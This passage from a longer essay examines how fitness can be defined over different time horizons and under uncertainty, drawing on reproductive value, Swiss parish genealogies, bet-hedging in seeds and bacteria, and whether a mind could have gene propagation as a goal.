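Biologists have a similar problem when they define fitness. The usual definition is the expected number of offspring. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) calculates this by multiplying an egg's chance of reaching adulthood by the number of offspring an adult can expect. If an egg has a 10 per cent chance of reaching adulthood and an adult can expect 20 offspring, the egg's fitness is 2.

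This definition misses any effect that first appears in the grandchildren. Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, cite a mutation in fruit flies that does not affect how many offspring a fly has but makes all of them sterile. Biologists could count grandchildren instead, but other species have mutations that cause sterility only after dozens of generations. Even a count long enough for every living species might later be too short, because evolution could produce longer delays.

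Sober makes the same point with the ratio of sons to daughters. Suppose one mother has five sons and five daughters, another has ten daughters, and males outnumber females two to one in their children's generation. Every child has one father and one mother, so if daughters average six children each, sons average only three. The first mother can expect 45 grandchildren and the second 60. Sober sees no limit in principle to how many generations a definition of fitness might have to cover, because what an organism does can affect the prospects of descendants it never meets.

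In 1953 the geneticist John Thoday defined fitness as the probability of having descendants after a very long time, and suggested 100 million years. He wanted a measure of evolutionary progress and did not mean to replace the ordinary definition. One objection, from Conrad Waddington, was that a change of climate many years after an animal's death would alter its fitness. Kimbrough (1980), in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology*, replies that the probability depends on the state of the world at the time of assessment, so later events do not change it, just as drawing a royal flush does not change the odds of drawing one.

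Theodosius Dobzhansky and Francisco Ayala raised an objection that is harder to answer, that nobody could estimate such a probability. Sober partly disagrees, because the family tree of a group of species can show that a new trait displaced an old one, even when nobody can recover offspring numbers from 60 million years ago. This helps a biologist studying the past, but not the farmer, who has to predict the future.

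Thoday's measure would be little use to the farmer even if she could calculate it. As Kimbrough points out, a line certain to have one descendant scores the same as one certain to have ten billion. For organisms that reproduce sexually, Thoday applied the measure to the whole set of living individuals that will some day have descendants in common. The farmer belongs to such a set along with most of her neighbours, and her choice between N and Q makes practically no difference to its chance of lasting 100 million years.

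The philosophers John Beatty and Susan Finsen gave the problem its standard form in 1989. They imagined two traits, one of which produces more offspring than the other until a certain date, then fewer, and eventually none. Sober sees no paradox, because the first trait has higher short-term fitness and the second has higher long-term fitness, and a long-term figure only summarises the short-term figures over some period. He compares the traits to two babies. One might have a 99 per cent chance of reaching 20 and then an 80 per cent chance of reaching 60, while the other's chances are 95 and 90 per cent. The first baby is more likely to reach 20, but the second is more likely to reach 60, by about 86 per cent to 79.

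Sober's answer is enough for a biologist, who can report both figures. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* makes the general point that the right measure depends partly on the research question. The farmer can't follow both plans, and she has no research question on which to base her choice of date. She could give herself a definite goal by deciding to count after fifty generations. But she would have chosen that number herself, since nothing that natural selection does determines it.

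### Counting for ever

Pence and Ramsey want a definition of fitness that applies to every evolving population, so they set no date at which the counting stops. They consider all the possible futures of an individual's line of descent as time goes to infinity. Their measure can therefore take account of sterility however late it appears.

An infinite horizon is a problem for a method that counts only the descendants alive at the end. Every line of descent will presumably die out, if only because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Both of the farmer's plans would then score zero, as would having no children. Thoday's probability has the same problem, since it falls to zero for every plan as the period grows longer.

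A population's expected size, averaged over possible futures, can grow without limit while its chance of surviving approaches zero. Sober describes a population of ten that has an equal chance each year of tripling or dying out. Its expected size grows by half every year and reaches 33.75 after three years, when there is a 7/8 chance that it has died out and a 1/8 chance that it has 270 members. Abrams (2009) cites arguments by John Gillespie that, of two types, the one with fewer expected offspring can be more likely to succeed in the long run.

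The best reply is to compare how fast lines of descent grow, and Pence and Ramsey build on a measure of this kind. If one line starts with ten members and grows by 1 per cent per generation, and another starts with five and grows by 2 per cent, the faster line overtakes in the seventy-first generation and stays ahead. Counting after a hundred generations or a thousand then gives the same ranking. Even if both lines die out on the same distant day, the faster one will have been larger for most of the time until then.

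One could also add up the number of carriers over time. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues propose this in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* for cases where selection keeps two types in a population side by side. They follow a new type from its arrival until it dies out, so the count ends at extinction. As a goal for the farmer, this would avoid the tie at zero. But she would have to treat one carrier who lives eighty years as equal to eighty who live one year each, and she might well prefer another rule.

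### Reproductive value and the steady world it needs

Biologists often summarise long-run prospects as reproductive value, the expected long-run genetic contribution of an individual of a given age or class, relative to others. In a simple example, an asexual animal has two stages of life, young and adult. Each year, half of the young survive and become adults. Each adult produces one young animal a year and has a 50% chance of surviving that year. The table gives the expected number of living members of a line, including its founder.

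| Years later | Line of one adult | Line of one young animal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.375 | 0.625 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.91 |
| Long run | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

The ratio swings about for a few years and then settles at 2, so an adult has twice the reproductive value of a young animal. In general, the expected size of a line after *t* years approaches

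*v* × *λᵗ*

where *λ* is the factor by which the population grows each year, and *v* depends only on the founder's class. Here *λ* is 1, and *v* is 4/3 for an adult and 2/3 for a young animal. Since *λᵗ* is the same for every founder, the farmer could compare values of *v* and forget about the horizon.

The formula holds under these conditions:

- The rates at which each class survives, matures and reproduces never change, and in particular do not depend on how common the line becomes.
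- Members of every class that can still breed are able to leave descendants in every other such class.
- The classes do not follow one another in a fixed cycle, as they would if every animal bred at exactly two years old and then died.

A long-run growth rate can still exist if the rates vary from year to year. The probability of any given sequence of good and bad years must then stay the same forever, and any sufficiently long run of years must contain good and bad ones in their usual proportions.

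Allele A, the one that made its carriers foul the water, violates the first condition. While it is rare, its carriers leave 1.6 offspring each, so projecting that rate forward would predict endless growth for an allele that ends in extinction. According to Doulcier (2020), comparisons of fitness also fail if the environment changes irreversibly, so fitness is not a general "forecast" of long-term success. Farming, cities and contraception all changed the human environment in ways that nobody has reversed.

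As Smith and colleagues make clear, a modeller assigns birth and death rates and derives the long-run outcome from them, so the result can only be as good as the assumption that the rates will last. Growth rates also leave out accidents. In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane calculated the chance that a new allele in a population of constant size would escape early extinction. If its carriers average 1 per cent more surviving offspring than everyone else, the chance is only about 2 per cent.

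### Ten generations in two Swiss parishes

Researchers can use historical family trees to test whether short counts predict long ones. In *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023) used records from Linthal and Elm, two parishes in the Swiss canton of Glarus, covering nearly 45,000 people born between 1562 and 1996. For 3,475 people born between 1575 and 1735, they estimated what share of the parish's gene pool in 1990 came from each. Without testing DNA, they assumed that each parent supplies half of a child's genome and averaged the expected fraction from each ancestor across everyone living in the parish. The estimates spanned about 320 years on average, or ten generations.

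Within each ten-year group of births in Linthal, the correlation between people's contributions in a given year and in 1990 eventually rose above 0.95 and stayed there for at least two generations. Contributions took about eight generations from birth to settle, so nobody could have known an ancestor's settled figure while that ancestor was alive. They settle sooner among song sparrows on the Canadian island of Mandarte. *Individuals’ expected genetic contributions to future generations, reproductive value, and short‐term metrics* traced the descendants of birds hatched between 1992 and 1994. The original birds' contributions after 12 or 13 years correlated at more than 0.95 with those after 20 years. In both species, then, the exact horizon matters little once it is long enough.

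Young and colleagues then tested how well four simpler measures predicted the contributions of 2,230 people with complete records. The percentages give the share of the variation in contributions that each model explained.

| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Length of life | 13 per cent |
| Children born | 28 per cent |
| Children who reached adulthood | 32 per cent |
| Grandchildren | 57 per cent |

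A model without any of these measures explained 1.4 per cent, so the number of children does help predict the distant future. But the number of children still left 72 per cent of the variation unexplained, and some of its success came from easy cases. The sample included people who died in childhood, and 43.5 per cent of all the people studied had no children, which guarantees a contribution of zero. Predicting that a childless person will have no descendants does not help the farmer choose between two and four children.

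Grandchildren predict the result better than children do, partly because they are a generation closer to it. The numbers of children and grandchildren had a correlation of 0.71, far enough below 1 that the plan with more children can have fewer grandchildren, as with N and Q. *The legacy of privilege* found a similar pattern in 239 female and 167 male spotted hyenas, where the number of grandoffspring tracked expected genetic contribution more closely than the number of offspring did.

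The usual pattern in Glarus did not resemble plan Q. Children from large families each made slightly larger contributions, whereas they should have made smaller ones if family size had harmed their prospects. Young and colleagues suggest that siblings may have helped one another, or that richer parents had more children and those children also did better. If wealth explains the result, it doesn't show that a given couple would have gained by having another child.

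Chance and migration account for part of what the counts failed to predict. By 1990, 73 per cent of the people studied had no descendants in their parish. About half had never had grandchildren, and about another fifth had grandchildren but no local descendants three centuries later. Many of these lines may survive elsewhere, because much of the loss came from emigration. A different catastrophe could have made prediction much worse. Young and colleagues report that offspring number explained 37 per cent of the variation in song sparrows, but at most 4 per cent in a population of house sparrows whose numbers had collapsed between the two measurements. They also note that a four-generation study in Sweden broadly agrees with theirs.

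Measuring fitness over a shorter period can show effects that a lifetime total misses. Scranton (2016) compared lifetime reproductive success with a yearly measure of performance in Finland between 1775 and 1950. By both measures, selection favoured people who started having children early and stopped late, and the strength of that selection stayed nearly constant. But the yearly measure separated survival from reproduction, and showed the short-term effects of a famine and a reversal of selection through survival. A biologist can use both measures, but someone who wanted to maximise her fitness would have to decide what to do when they disagreed.

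### Descendants who carry none of the ancestor's DNA

A child receives half of each parent's genome, so the expected fraction of a person's genome falls to a quarter in a grandchild and an eighth in a great-grandchild. After ten generations it is 1/1,024 along any one line of descent. But a person's genes need not disappear. If everyone has two children and no two descendants have children together, one woman has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, who together carry the equivalent of one whole genome, as her two children did. In the farmer's case, the seven great-grandchildren under plan N carry 7/8 of a genome between them, and the six under plan Q carry 6/8.

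These fractions are averages, and for distant ancestors the actual amount is often zero. DNA passes down in long blocks. Each parent gives a child 23 chromosomes, made by splicing together the parent's own two sets at roughly 34 places. The DNA that someone has from one parent therefore traces back to ancestors ten generations ago in about 23 + 9 × 34 = 329 blocks, or about 660 for both parents. The family tree has 1,024 places in that generation, so at least a third of them must have supplied no block. If the blocks are distributed at random, about half supplied none.

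Counting descendants and counting DNA therefore give different results over long periods. The farmer might have a tenth-generation descendant with none of her DNA. Pence and Ramsey discuss the objection that distant descendants are only minimally related to their ancestors. This objection has more force against a person's goal than against a definition of fitness. A biologist can trace a line of descent for as long as it lasts, but someone who cares about her own genes may see little reason to care about a descendant who inherited none of them.

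A child inherits either a whole copy of an allele or none, so a single allele is not halved each generation as a person's share of ancestry is. Someone could therefore want one particular allele to spread over ten thousand generations without that goal becoming any vaguer. But unless the allele is very rare, many strangers carry it too, and after ten generations that person's descendants would be hardly more likely to have it than the strangers' descendants.

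## Choosing when the future environment is unknown

Plan N did well for the farmer only because the town prospered. If the town had failed, her landless grandchildren might have had few children, and plan Q would have been ahead at every count after the first. Even someone who has decided what to count and when to count it must act before she knows which climates, rivals, customs and technologies her descendants will meet. Critics infer that nobody can aim at spreading genes, because nobody can tell which act would spread them.

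The standard reply is that most goals involve uncertainty, and that any agent can deal with it by maximising an expected value. Suppose plan N leads to seven great-grandchildren if the town prospers and three if it fails, while plan Q leads to six either way. If the town prospers with probability *p*, the expected number under N is 3 + 4*p*, so the farmer should choose N if *p* is above 3/4 and Q if it is below.

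To use this method, the farmer needs a probability for each future and a quantity to average. Averaging the number of descendants, the obvious choice, can favour a plan that nearly always does worse over several generations.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Suppose that good and bad years are equally common, and that animals live for one year and breed once. Specialists do very well in good years and badly in bad ones, while generalists do moderately well in both.

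| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring in a good year | 3 | 1.3 |
| Offspring in a bad year | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Size of the line after ten years of each kind (start = 1) | 0.006 | 36 |

The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the two figures, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. The geometric mean predicts the last row because growth multiplies from year to year. A good year and a bad year, in either order, multiply the specialist's line by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and ten such pairs reduce it to about 0.006 of its original size.

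The arithmetic mean still gives the correct expected size. Averaged over every possible sequence of twenty years, the specialist's line grows about 12,000-fold and the generalist's only 38-fold. But more than a quarter of the specialist's average comes from one sequence, twenty good years in a row, which has about a one-in-a-million chance and would multiply the line by 3.5 billion. After twenty years, the generalist's line has about a 94 per cent chance of being the larger. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, trace such results to the difference between the arithmetic and geometric means. Sober's population that either triples or dies out is an extreme case.

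An agent that prefers the generalist can still maximise an expected value if it averages the logarithm of each year's growth, as Smith and colleagues do when they calculate long-run growth. The plan with the highest average logarithm also has the highest geometric mean. The expected-value reply works with either average, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Shared and independent risks

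The specialist's line shrinks because all its members have their bad years together. If each lived in a separate place with its own weather, about half of a large line would have good weather in any given year, and the line would grow by a factor of (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6 every year. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) states the general rule that growth depends on the arithmetic mean when conditions vary from one individual to another, and on the geometric mean when they vary for the whole population at once.

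Many real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the animals live in several valleys with independent weather, and each year's young spread evenly over all of them. The long-run growth rates are then:

| Number of valleys | Specialist, growth per year | Generalist, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −23 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 2 | 11 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 3 | 29 per cent | 20 per cent |
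| Very many | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |

With three valleys, the specialist is already the better choice, although the odds of a good year in each valley have not changed. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) likewise note in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* that a population survives much better if its members disperse to places with different histories.

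The farmer's descendants face risks of both kinds. If one child drowns, the others are no more likely to drown, but a drought harms everyone who stays on the land. The farmer therefore needs to know how likely each disaster is and how many of her descendants it would strike at once. Sending some of the children to town protects the family against drought, much as a second valley protects the specialists.

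### Bet-hedging in seeds

*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) defines bet-hedging as a strategy that raises geometric mean fitness at the cost of a lower arithmetic mean. The generalist is a conservative bet-hedger, because each individual copes with both kinds of year. A diversifying bet-hedger produces offspring of different types, so that some suit whichever kind of year comes.

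A small bird in winter may store extra fat against a cold night, although the weight makes it slower to escape predators. If the fat raises the bird's own arithmetic mean fitness, Haaland and colleagues call it insurance rather than bet-hedging, which would lower that mean.

The classic model of diversifying bet-hedging comes from Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*. It concerns annual plants whose seeds can either germinate or stay dormant in the soil. In the simple version that Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, set out, a seed that germinates produces *Y* new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed survives the year with probability *V*. If a fraction *q* of the seeds germinate, the number of seeds changes by these factors:

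good year: (1 − *q*)*V* + *qY*

bad year: (1 − *q*)*V*

If good years occur with frequency *p*, long-run growth is fastest when

*q* = (*pY* − *V*) / (*Y* − *V*)

provided that *pY* is greater than *V*. Otherwise no seed should germinate. When *Y* is very large, the best fraction is close to *p*, so if six years in ten are good, about 60 per cent of the seeds should germinate.

Law and Xue use *Y* = 4 and *V* = 0.9. If half of all years are good, the results are:

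| Seeds that germinate | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 35 per cent | 1.99 | 0.59 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 80 per cent | 3.38 | 0.18 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A plant whose seeds all germinate has the highest arithmetic mean, but its line dies out in the first bad year. A plant whose seeds never germinate also dies out, more slowly, as its seeds decay. The best fraction to germinate is about 35 per cent. Dormant seeds would have done better to germinate in a good year, but they keep the line going through a bad one.

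Real plants fit the model reasonably well. Law and Xue cite evidence that fewer seeds germinate where the local environment is more variable. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes delayed germination in that desert as a clearly demonstrated case of bet-hedging.

### Bet-hedging in bacteria

In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (2009), Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues watched bet-hedging evolve in the laboratory, whereas field studies find it long after it evolved. They founded twelve lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from one ancestor and took each through sixteen rounds of selection, alternating between still and shaken tubes of broth. In each round they let the bacteria multiply until some formed colonies that looked different from those of the round's founder. They then started the next round with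 the descendants of a single cell of the new type and discarded everything else.

A line could therefore continue only by producing a new kind of colony, and at first every line did this by mutation. In two of the twelve lines, however, bacteria evolved that could do it without a new mutation. Their cells switch at random between having an outer capsule and lacking one, so a single genotype forms both opaque and translucent colonies. The bacteria could therefore produce one kind when Beaumont and colleagues excluded the other. In both lines, the switching bacteria lasted for the remaining seven rounds. None of the control lines, in which the researchers always kept the ancestral colony type, evolved switching.

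Beaumont and colleagues also tested whether switching explained this persistence. They put one of the switching types through the same regime but no longer counted its alternative colonies as new. Mutants with new colony types drove it to extinction every time.

That type differed from the original ancestor by nine mutations. The last of them, in a gene called *carB*, caused switching when the researchers inserted it into the type's immediate ancestor, and switching stopped when they reversed it. The mutation also made the bacteria grow faster than that ancestor in still broth, which was enough to explain how it became common. Switching could therefore spread because of this immediate advantage, and its value as a hedge appeared in the rounds that followed.

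The advantage depended on earlier mutations. In the original ancestor, the *carB* mutation caused switching but slowed growth. When Beaumont and colleagues repeated one round of the experiment many times, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 from the original ancestor.

The experiment shows that selection can produce bet-hedging, but not how often it does so in nature, because the conditions strongly favoured switching. Without the restriction to a single cell, faster-growing bacteria that did not switch would have eliminated the switching type. Beaumont and colleagues compare their regime to an immune system that attacks the forms of a microbe it has already encountered, and many disease-causing microbes switch their surface molecules at random.

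### What selection can do without foresight

Selection can bring the germination fraction close to the value in Cohen's formula, even though no seed knows how often good years occur. Lines in which too many seeds germinate lose most of their members in bad years, while those in which too few germinate grow more slowly than other lines in good years. The germination fraction that persists therefore reflects how often each kind of year occurred in the past.

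Selection can exploit weather patterns that no plant senses. Law and Xue simulated bad spells that lasted about five years. Seeds that germinated in the middle of a spell left no offspring, so the age of a surviving dormant seed carried some information about when the spell would end. Plants whose chance of germinating depended on seed age multiplied faster in the long run than plants whose seeds germinated in the same fraction every year. When each year's weather was independent of the last, depending on seed age gave no advantage.

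The bacteria did not need to predict which colony type would succeed next either. The founder's type lost in every round, so a cell that switched type at random could exploit this rule without representing it.

But selection cannot favour generalists for an advantage they will have only in a future bad year. If specialists make up 1 per cent of a population and generalists the rest, five good years in a row raise the specialists' share to about 40 per cent, and ten raise it to about 98 per cent. In a small population, the last generalists might disappear just before the bad year in which they would have done better than the specialists.

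A germination fraction that suited the old odds can also do badly when the odds change. Suppose good years fall from one in two to one in four, while 35 per cent of the seeds in Law and Xue's example go on germinating. After twenty typical years, about 1 per cent of the original number of seeds would be left. If only 3 per cent germinated, which is the best fraction under the new odds, about 13 per cent would be left. Selection may eventually lower the fraction, but only through the deaths of plants with the old fraction, and only if suitable variants exist.

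Conditions with no precedent are worse still. Smith and colleagues give the example of a prolonged hard freeze, which could prevent seeds from germinating in the proportion their genes normally produce. Selection cannot respond to a danger before it has killed anything, but a botanist who expected the freeze could move some seeds indoors. A mind that wanted to spread genes would have the same advantage, though it would need some idea of how likely the danger was.

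### Whether uncertainty makes the aim undefined

The farmer could estimate the probability of drought from past harvests. She has no similar record for the invention of the railway or the contraceptive pill, and if she lived in 1750 she would probably not have thought of either. This is a serious practical difficulty, but her aim is still defined. A doctor who wants a patient to live has a definite aim even if the disease is new and nobody knows which drug works. Two doctors who prescribe different drugs may share that aim and disagree only about which drug will achieve it.

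Biologists treat fitness in a similar way. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* distinguishes between the fitness a researcher calculates from a sample of organisms and the underlying value it estimates. That value depends on probabilities that nobody observes directly, and a poor estimate doesn't show that the value doesn't exist.

It is less clear that a unique event, such as the rise of a particular town, has an underlying probability. The farmer might have to rely on her own degree of confidence, which might be vague. If she can say only that the town's chance of prospering is between 50 and 90 per cent, she cannot use expected values to choose between N and Q, because the better choice changes at 75 per cent. But once she has settled what to count and when, she still knows that seven great-grandchildren are better than six, however little she knows about the town. If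 she had not set a date for counting, she could know the whole future under both plans and still be unable to say which had done better.

A ranking of outcomes does not by itself rank gambles, so uncertainty leaves one part of the aim unspecified. The farmer might want the largest expected number of descendants, the fastest long-run growth, or the best chance that her line survives, and these aims can favour different plans. In Smith and colleagues' model of a seed bank, the germination fraction that gives a new mutant the best chance of taking over the population is lower than the one that gives the fastest long-run growth.

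A strategy can have the higher geometric mean and still give a line a lower chance of survival. Okabe and colleagues simulated a hedging strategy that leaves 0.8 or 0.79 offspring, depending on the year, and a specialist that leaves 0.6 or 1. The hedger has the higher geometric mean, and its populations survived more often for the first thirty generations. After about forty generations, the specialist's populations were more likely to survive, probably because a long run of good years could keep their size steady, while the hedger's populations shrank every year. By then nearly all the populations of both kinds had died out, so the difference was very small.

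The farmer has to choose an attitude to risk herself, as she had to choose a date, and an engineer building a gene-spreading machine would have to choose one for it. Natural selection doesn't make this choice for her. Under shared risk, the types with the highest geometric mean usually take over, but that only predicts which types will be common. It gives her no reason to share their attitude to risk. If she cares only about the expected number of copies of her genes, she can consistently back the specialist and accept that her line will probably vanish. Once she has chosen, her aim is definite, though her ignorance of the future makes it hard to pursue, and sometimes impossible to pursue with any confidence.

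## Whether a brain could detect or represent gene propagation

Once the farmer has settled what to count, when to count it and how much risk to take, she has a definite aim, but she may be unable to tell whether her actions serve it. Animals learn a great deal from consequences, as when a rat presses a lever more often because food follows. A brain could learn to spread genes in this way only if it could detect something that followed acts that spread genes and didn't follow other acts.

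Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, argue that an organism cannot inspect its surroundings and "decide" which course of action will maximise its inclusive fitness. They had met many biologists and anthropologists who assumed that it can, and they saw this assumption as a veiled way of crediting the organism with a mysterious and omniscient power of learning.

### The case against a general rule

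If the mind ran on the single rule "do whatever maximises your inclusive fitness", a person would need some observable measure to compare acts. Cosmides and Tooby suppose, for simplicity, that this measure is the number of grandchildren a person has by the end of life, and then apply the rule to a choice between eating fruit and eating faeces.

Someone who eats fruit and has nine grandchildren cannot know how many he would have had if he had eaten dung, and trying dung might kill him. Copying his neighbours helps only if they have already solved the problem. Comparing their numbers of grandchildren would not isolate the effect of diet, because they also differ in health, wealth and luck. The results would also come two generations too late to help him choose. He could choose correctly by smell, but he would then be relying on smell instead of the number of grandchildren. Dung disgusts people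 and attracts dung flies because their brains evolved differently, and this evolved disgust is exactly the kind of specialised equipment that the general rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

What counts as a mistake also changes from one part of life to another. It is a mistake to choose a close relative as a sexual partner, often a mistake to pass one over when giving help, and a mistake to go near one during a contagious illness. A learner who discovered the benefits of avoiding relatives as sexual partners, and generalised, would do badly when giving help. These mistakes have nothing in common except that they lower inclusive fitness, which nobody can see, hear or feel. If a woman has sex with a relative and later loses the baby, she can't pick out the cause from everything else she did around the time of conception.

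There are also too many acts to compare. When a tiger charges, a person could run, hide, turn a cartwheel or file his toenails, and if he follows the general rule, he can't exclude any of these until he has worked out how many grandchildren each would lead to. With only 100 possible acts each minute, he would have a million possible sequences for the next three minutes and 10^120 for the next hour.

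Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind must contain many specialised mechanisms, each with its own cues and its own standard of success. For example, a newly hatched herring gull pecks at a red dot on its mother's beak, and she responds by bringing up food. Neither bird needs any information about grandchildren. Cosmides and Tooby later called such organisms adaptation-executers, meaning that they run evolved mechanisms without calculating what would maximise their fitness. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase for the title of his post.

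The anthropologist Donald Symons made a similar criticism of the idea that people have a general striving to reproduce, which Turke and Betzig had read into their birth figures from Ifaluk. In his view, the goals that human minds represent do not include maximising fitness. People want to get warm or to protect a child, and no further striving directs these wants. It is hard to see what such a striving could contribute, since a cold person who wanted only to reproduce would still need something else to make him look for a fire. Cosmides and Tooby compare a general striving of this kind to the commandment to love one's neighbour as oneself, which does not settle who should pay when the neighbour's ox falls into one's pit. The rabbis of the Talmud had to work out such cases one by one.

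Language models have weakened part of the 1987 argument. Cosmides and Tooby supported it with the failures of the artificial intelligence of their time, which could hardly move a block without a lot of built-in knowledge, and with Noam Chomsky's argument that general-purpose conditioning could not produce English grammar. Language models have since learned grammar from text, with no grammar built in, so general learning is much more powerful than it looked in 1987. But a language model learns by predicting the next word, and it can immediately compare each prediction with the actual word. The argument about grandchildren still holds because it concerns a learner that never gets such a comparison.

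### A basket of food for a cousin

Suppose the farmer has a basket of food to spare and her cousin's family is short of food. By Hamilton's rule, an allele for sharing with cousins can spread if the food helps the cousin's reproduction more than eight times as much as it harms the farmer's. If the basket raises the cousin's expected number of surviving children by 0.001 and lowers the farmer's by 0.0001, sharing is slightly better, because one eighth of 0.001 is 0.000125, which is more than 0.0001.

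The farmer knows none of these numbers. If she shares the food, this is what she can observe:

| When | What she observes | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| That evening | Her own children eat less, and her cousin is grateful | Whether either fact will affect how many children survive |
| That year | Her cousin brings her firewood, or doesn't | Whether the firewood makes up for the food |
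| Ten years later | How many of her cousin's children are alive | How many would have been alive without the basket |
| Forty years later | The grandchildren on both sides | How many there would have been without the basket |

The last two rows contain the relevant information, but it is mixed with the effects of thousands of other meals, several illnesses and the weather. To isolate the basket's effect, the farmer would have to compare what happened to her cousin's family with what would have happened if she had kept the basket at home.

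She might try to learn from other people's cousins. If the number of surviving children has a standard deviation of two, she would have to compare about 32 million cousins who received a basket with 32 million who did not for a difference of 0.001 to reach twice its standard error. A lifelong habit of sharing would be easier to assess. If 200 baskets raise the cousin's expected number of surviving children by 0.2, about 800 cousins in each group would be enough. But the farmer probably has only a dozen cousins. Also, the cousins who receive food are usually the hungry ones, who would have lost more children anyway, so a learner who simply compared the two groups could easily conclude that gifts of food increase child deaths.

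Her brain will respond to the early feedback. If she enjoys her cousin's gratitude, she is more likely to share again, but for the same reason she will share with a grateful stranger. The feedback trains her to produce gratitude. It would train her to help relatives only if gratitude and relatedness went together, or if some other mechanism already made her care more about relatives.

Natural selection can still favour sharing with cousins, even though nobody can observe that it works. If some people carry an allele that makes them slightly more generous to cousins, the allele's share after many generations reflects the combined effect of all the baskets its carriers gave. Each carrier's contribution may be tiny and mostly luck, but luck tends to average out over a large population, so no one has to attribute a particular grandchild to a particular basket.

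The long delay is the least serious of the farmer's difficulties. A program that learns chess by playing also gets no result until the game ends, and then has to work out which of its forty moves contributed to it. It does this by playing millions of games and learning which positions usually lead to a win. The farmer has only one life, which ends before the result is in, and she can't repeat it with the basket left at home.

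### The chess program that executes instructions

A commenter on *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* argued that an animal running evolved mechanisms can still be pursuing a goal, and that denying this confuses how a system works with why it does what it does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, executes instructions. We can describe it as pursuing winning positions, because executing the instructions is how it pursues them. In the same way, the commenter thinks, organisms maximise their *expected* fitness. They may fail in unfamiliar surroundings because their expectations no longer match reality, but Deep Blue can also misjudge a position and lose.

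The commenter is right that the two descriptions are compatible. Every system with a goal works by some mechanism, so the fact that people execute adaptations does not rule out that they have goals, or even that fitness is one of them. Whether it is depends on what the mechanism does.

The description fits Deep Blue because it generates possible moves and compares the resulting positions using a score that its programmers designed to reflect the chances of winning. It will give up its queen, which normally adds a lot to the score, if its search shows that the sacrifice forces checkmate. Another commenter pointed out that living things do nothing similar with fitness. They think about surviving, eating and finding mates, but no part of that process checks the result against the number of their descendants.

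The first commenter replied that every maximiser has to use some internal stand-in for what it maximises. Deep Blue can't search to the end of most games, so it often maximises a score based on things like material and the safety of its king. If it still counts as pursuing victory, perhaps a person who pursues food and sex counts as pursuing gene propagation.

Deep Blue stops relying on the stand-in as soon as its search can reach checkmate. Human desires don't give way like this. Someone who learns that his taste for sugar will leave him with fewer descendants may eat less of it for his health or looks, but seldom for the sake of having more descendants, and the sugar tastes as good as before. Yudkowsky claims in the post that nobody with the deliberate goal of maximising inclusive genetic fitness would ever eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is an exaggeration, since one cookie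 makes almost no difference and refusing it could offend a potential partner's family. But a person with that goal would at least give up cookies whenever eating them reduced their fitness, as Deep Blue gives up its queen when doing so leads to checkmate.

It is also unclear what "expected" means for a creature with no expectations about fitness. A biologist can average the number of offspring that a trait produced in past environments. That average helps to explain why the trait exists, but the biologist calculates it, not the creature. The commenter spoke even of the "expectations" of plants, meaning that the world is much as it was for their ancestors. In this sense the claim is probably true of most organisms, but it is a claim about their history. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Phillips screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, although its designer wanted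 people to be able to turn screws. It does not adapt because that purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Evolution had no designer, so there was no mind to hold such a purpose.

### Training signals and goals

A training signal is feedback that changes a system's behaviour, whether or not the system represents or wants what the feedback measures. The signal has to reach the system while the system can still change, and vary with what the system did. To pursue a goal, a mind needs a concept of the outcome and some model of how its actions affect that outcome, but it does not need to measure the outcome.

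A man who buys life insurance to keep his family comfortable after his death will never find out whether it did. He relies on what he knows about insurers, rents and the price of food, much of which he can check while he is alive. We would still say that his goal is his family's comfort, not the pleasant feeling he has when he signs the policy.

The farmer could pursue gene propagation in this way if she knew some genetics. She would reason that her relatedness to her cousin is 1/8, guess that the basket will do the cousin's children more than eight times as much good as it would do her own, and share it. Her guess might be badly wrong, and she would never learn what became of the alleles, but their spread would still be her reason for sharing. One sign of this would be that she would keep the food if she found out her cousin was adopted and she expected no favours in return.

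The measurability objection therefore shows that a brain couldn't learn to spread genes with gene propagation itself as the reward, but not that a mind couldn't have gene propagation as a goal. In 1992 Cosmides and Tooby, citing Symons, wrote that goals such as having as many offspring as possible are probably impossible to build into any computational system. Their argument doesn't support so strong a claim. Two of the difficulties they raise, that standards of success differ between domains and that the possible acts are endless, affect anyone with a general goal. A doctor who wants her patients to live uses one standard for a fracture and another for a fever. Someone who wants to catch a train could do countless irrelevant things, such as singing, but doesn't stop to consider them. People cope with general goals by dividing them into smaller ones and relying on habit for most of the details.

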